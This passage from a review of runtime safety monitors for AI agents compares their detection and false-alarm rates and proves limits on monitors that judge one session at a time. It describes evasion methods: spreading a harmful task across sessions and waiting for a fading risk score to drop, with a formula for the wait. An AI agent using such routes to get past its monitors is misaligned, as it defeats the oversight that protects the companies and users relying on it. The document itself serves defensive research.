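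Harm that happens in a single action gives a monitor less opportunity to warn. On ASSE-Security, which covers data leaks, stolen credentials and hidden instructions, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 34.8% of unsafe runs, with an average lead of 0.61 steps. The paper defines this average over early interventions only, but each of those leads by at least one step, so 0.61 is probably the average over all unsafe runs. Two human reviewers chose the same first hazardous step in 79.6% of cases, so small differences in lead time may come from inconsistent labeling.

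### Detection and false alarms

The table shows how often the monitors caught unsafe runs and how often they interrupted safe ones. For StepSafe and StepGuard, an unsafe run counts as caught only if the monitor intervened by the last preventable step. The two false-alarm rates for TRACES are calculated from its accuracy, recall and F1 score, because Li and colleagues' main results don't include them.

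| Monitor | Benchmark | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamGuard | SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| DreamGuard | AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| DreamGuard | ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |
| DreamGuard, current step only | ASSE-Security | 100% | 73.7% |
| TRACES | ATBench | 91.9% | About 21% |
| TRACES, each step scored separately | ATBench | 61.6% | About 8% |
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | Five benchmarks | 72.4% | 20.0% |
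| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | Five benchmarks | 78.3% | 25.2% |
| StepGuard, tested by Gu and colleagues | Five benchmarks | 67.3% | 21.5% |

DreamGuard's near-perfect result on SafetyDrift is probably based on few runs. Every detection and false-alarm rate that Lin and colleagues report for that benchmark is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests about 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. One false alarm in 27 safe runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 19%. The monitor's training data and thresholds also came from SafetyDrift, and it did worse on every other benchmark.

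TRACES's performance also depends on its training data. It reached up to 97.6% accuracy on ASSE-Security when Li and colleagues trained it on that benchmark. When Lin and colleagues trained it on SafetyDrift instead, it interrupted 36.1% of safe ASSE-Security runs.

Two of the comparisons in the table show how seeing the earlier steps helps a monitor. DreamGuard without its running summary caught every unsafe ASSE-Security run but interrupted nearly three quarters of the safe ones. The history evidently helped, but it may have helped less than this comparison suggests, because both versions used thresholds set on SafetyDrift. A higher threshold would have reduced the simpler version's false alarms but made it miss some unsafe runs. Lin and colleagues ran this comparison on ASSE-Security, where most hazards are immediate, and not on SafetyDrift, where history should matter most.

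For TRACES, tracking the whole run raised detection by 30 percentage points and false alarms by about 13. The benefit was much smaller while runs were still in progress. On a measure of how well scores separate unsafe from safe unfinished runs, where 50 is chance, the full monitor scored 77.9 and the version that scored each step separately scored 76.1.

Zheng et al. and Gu et al. compare their monitors with others and test different ways of training them, but neither reports a version that sees only the proposed action, so their results don't show how much of the performance comes from seeing the history. Model size also affects performance. With the same prompt as StepSafe, GPT-5.6 Sol missed 18.0% of unsafe runs and interrupted 17.5% of safe ones, both lower than the rates for either version of StepSafe. The main advantage of a small open model is that a company can run it cheaply on its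 own machines.

Recorded runs can't show what an agent does after a monitor blocks it, so live tests are more informative. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a similar set of tasks, StepGuard reduced the average success rate of attacks by 77.3%, while the share of useful work the agent completed fell by 2.8 points. Lin and colleagues tested DreamGuard live on 48 unsafe and 52 ordinary tasks. With DreamGuard, 35 of the unsafe tasks ended safely, up from 9, and the agent completed 47 of the ordinary tasks, down from 49. But these runs lasted at most six steps, which leaves little time for a hazard to build up.

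DreamGuard is also fast, at about 25 milliseconds per check. Two competing monitors, which use a language model to reason about each step, took about 6 and 11 seconds. Over 100 actions, DreamGuard would add about 2.5 seconds of waiting, while the other two would add about 10 and 18 minutes.

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* compresses the conversation so far into a safety signal and feeds it into the agent's own model before the model generates its next action, instead of running a separate check. This reduced the success rate of attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns to below 8%, compared with roughly 20% to 34% for the strongest competing method. The method needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents its model from a provider can't add it. It also produces no separate verdict for a person to review.

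False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use than in these tests, because unsafe runs are much rarer. Suppose 1% of a company's runs are unsafe and its monitor performs as DreamGuard did on ASSE-Security. In 10,000 runs, it catches 77 of the 100 unsafe ones and interrupts about 970 of the 9,900 safe ones. About 93% of its alarms are then false, and staff may well start dismissing them, just as users approve permission prompts out of habit. For half the alarms to be genuine at the same detection rate, the monitor would have to interrupt fewer than 0.8% of safe runs.

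Gu and colleagues train StepSafe to reduce its false alarms. When it repeatedly stops the same kind of harmless step in training, it writes a rule explaining why that kind of step is acceptable. The training program tests the rule on similar cases and keeps it only if it prevents at least half of the false alarms without letting through any known violations. This raised the share of safe runs that finished without interruption from 77.1% to 80.0%, so one in five was still interrupted.

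### When the evidence is spread over several sessions

All four monitors judge one run at a time. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that receive one goal and work unattended over many sessions. In each session, the agent finds work, for example in an issue tracker, does it, checks the result and saves notes for the next session. The safeguards usually reset between sessions, so an attacker can spread the parts of a harmful task across several sessions.

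Wu and colleagues prove a limit on what a monitor confined to single sessions can detect. Let V₁, …, V_N be everything the monitor can read in each of N sessions, including any notes the agent recalls. Suppose an attack and some harmless series of sessions produce these views with exactly the same probabilities. Then

P(alarm during the attack) = P(alarm during the harmless series).

A monitor that catches 90% of such attacks also raises an alarm in 90% of the matching harmless series, which is no better than chance. An alarm depends only on what the monitor reads and any random choices it makes, so if those are the same in both cases, the alarms are too. A more capable model doesn't help, and neither does remembering all the earlier views, because the whole series matches.

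This condition is hard to meet because the complete series of sessions has to match, even if each session looks harmless by itself. That includes the session in which the parts come together, where the monitor may see the earlier parts side by side if the agent recalls them. Wu and colleagues don't claim that their own test of an attack assembled across sessions meets the condition.

The same limit can apply without an attacker. Suppose agents at two companies delete the last snapshot of a table in one session and drop the table in the next, leaving identical logs. At one company, an employee has kept another copy of the table. No monitor can determine from the logs which company has lost its data, but querying the storage system can show where a copy remains.

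Wu and colleagues also propose evidence from outside the sessions as a remedy. A system could record where each request came from, who authorised it and whether the system has refused it before. They show that a monitor with these records can detect every attack without false alarms, but they assume there is a check that always separates attacks from harmless work.

### Waiting for a risk score to fall

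A monitor could instead carry a risk score from one session to the next and let it fade, so that one old warning doesn't restrict the agent forever. Wu and colleagues show that an attacker can simply wait. If suspicious evidence sets the score to ρ, each quiet session multiplies it by γ, and the gate blocks risky actions while the score is at least θ, then the gate reopens after

k = ⌊log(ρ/θ) / log(1/γ)⌋ + 1

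sessions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With ρ = 0.8, θ = 0.5 and γ = 0.7, the score falls to 0.56 after one quiet session and 0.39 after two, so the attacker waits for two. With γ = 0.99, the wait is 47 sessions. Slower fading lengthens the wait, but for an agent that runs indefinitely any fixed wait is short. The result assumes that no new evidence arrives in the meantime and that the gate depends only on this score.

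The LoopHarness system stops the score from fading once the agent's work has broken a rule that a program can check. For example, a request may claim to come from a more trusted source than its channel allows, or somebody may have altered the stored notes. A suspicious verdict from a language model raises the score, but the score can still fade. An action's serious effects alone don't stop it from fading either, since an authorised deletion is no sign of an attack.

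LoopHarness also limits the total number of irreversible actions that nobody authorised. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected number U over any number of sessions satisfies

E[U] ≤ B + m − 1 + m/δ,

where B is a budget for suspicious irreversible actions, m is the most irreversible actions possible in one session, and δ is the lowest chance that a checking model catches a violation the fixed rules accept. If B = 3, m = 2 and δ = 0.5, the limit is 8, whether the agent runs for ten sessions or ten thousand.

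The first part of the bound, B + m − 1, covers violations that the rules recognise. The system counts these and halts the agent when the count reaches B. The count can be at most B − 1 at a check that lets the agent continue, and up to m more actions may run before the next check. The second part covers violations that only the checking model can catch. The model catches each session containing such a violation with probability at least δ, so on average at most 1/δ such sessions occur before the agent halts, each with up to m actions.

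The proof requires every irreversible action to pass through the counting gate, and nothing, including a restart, may lower the count. Each detection must halt the agent, and the chance of detection must stay at or above δ whatever the attacker has learned. That minimum chance of detection is the hardest requirement to guarantee. If the checking model can't distinguish a violation from permitted work, it flags both equally often, so δ can't be higher than its false-alarm rate. With δ = 0.01 in the example above, the limit rises from 8 to 204.

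The bound is also on the number of actions, not the damage they cause, and one irreversible action can destroy a company's records. In the original database example, neither deletion would count towards the bound, because the company had authorised both.

### How well did the non-fading score work?

Wu and colleagues tested LoopHarness on 200 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a public benchmark, arranged into series of ten sessions. Attacks succeeded in 88.4% to 97.6% of cases against the baselines and in 0.1% against LoopHarness. When there was no attack, the agent completed 96.9% of the target tasks with LoopHarness, only slightly fewer than the 97.4% it completed with no defence.

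Wu and colleagues designed the attacks themselves, however, and aimed each of the five types at one component of their defence, LoopHarness. Four of the types left evidence only in records that span several sessions, which the baselines didn't use. With a defence that covered single sessions, 97.6% of attacks succeeded, the same share as with no defence. When the researchers removed LoopHarness's components one at a time, the matching type of attack almost always succeeded. Each component therefore stops the type of attack it was designed for, but attacks designed by somebody else could exploit other gaps. The researchers also ran the main test only once, with a single combination of models.

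The gap was much smaller for attacks that left evidence within a session. The single-session defence let through 2.9% of these over 5 sessions and 6.2% over 10, and LoopHarness let through none. The single-session defence's rate was still 6.2% over 20 sessions, so it didn't keep rising as it would if each session added the same independent risk.

The cleanest experiment changed only how the risk score carried over.

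| Quiet sessions before the risky action | Score resets each session | Score fades | Score stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% of attacks succeed | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0% |

The fading score failed after two sessions, as the formula predicts. But a score that never fades can stop the agent from working. LoopHarness has no procedure for clearing a warning, and in a test with the score locked, it never completed all of an agent's tasks. A company would need someone with the authority to investigate and lift warnings. If that person lifts them as readily as most users approve prompts, an attacker could again succeed just by waiting.

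### What can monitors and hazard analysis give each other?

A hazard analysis can supply the training examples that these monitors lack. The context table for dropping a database table lists the conditions that make the command safe or dangerous. A developer could generate two runs for each pair of rows, identical except that a snapshot still exists in only one of them. A monitor trained on such pairs would have to learn what makes the command dangerous, because nothing else differs.

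The analysis also shows what the monitor needs to read, such as the current number of restorable copies. The monitor adds little when a fixed rule can check such a variable, and is more useful for hazards that no simple variable captures, such as an email that reveals a medical appointment without naming it.

LoopHarness similarly needs the owner to declare what the agent may do, because its rules can't recognise a violation otherwise. Wu and colleagues describe the remaining risk as the gap between that declaration and what the owner wants. Safety constraints from a hazard analysis, such as always keeping one copy of the tax records, can narrow this gap.

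Monitors can also improve the hazard analysis by revealing contexts that the analysts missed. When a monitor flags a run that matches no hazard on the list, an analyst can look for the condition that made the run dangerous and add it to the context table. StepSafe is better suited to this than DreamGuard because its output includes the constraint that the agent has apparently broken and the earlier step that supports the verdict, whereas DreamGuard produces only scores. A monitor trained on known kinds of harm may miss a new kind, so analysts would also have to review some of the runs it did not flag.

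Monitors can also provide the numbers that STPA leaves out. Records of real runs would show how often each dangerous context occurs and how many seconds pass between the first signal and the last preventable step. A company could then compare that time with how long its staff need to respond.
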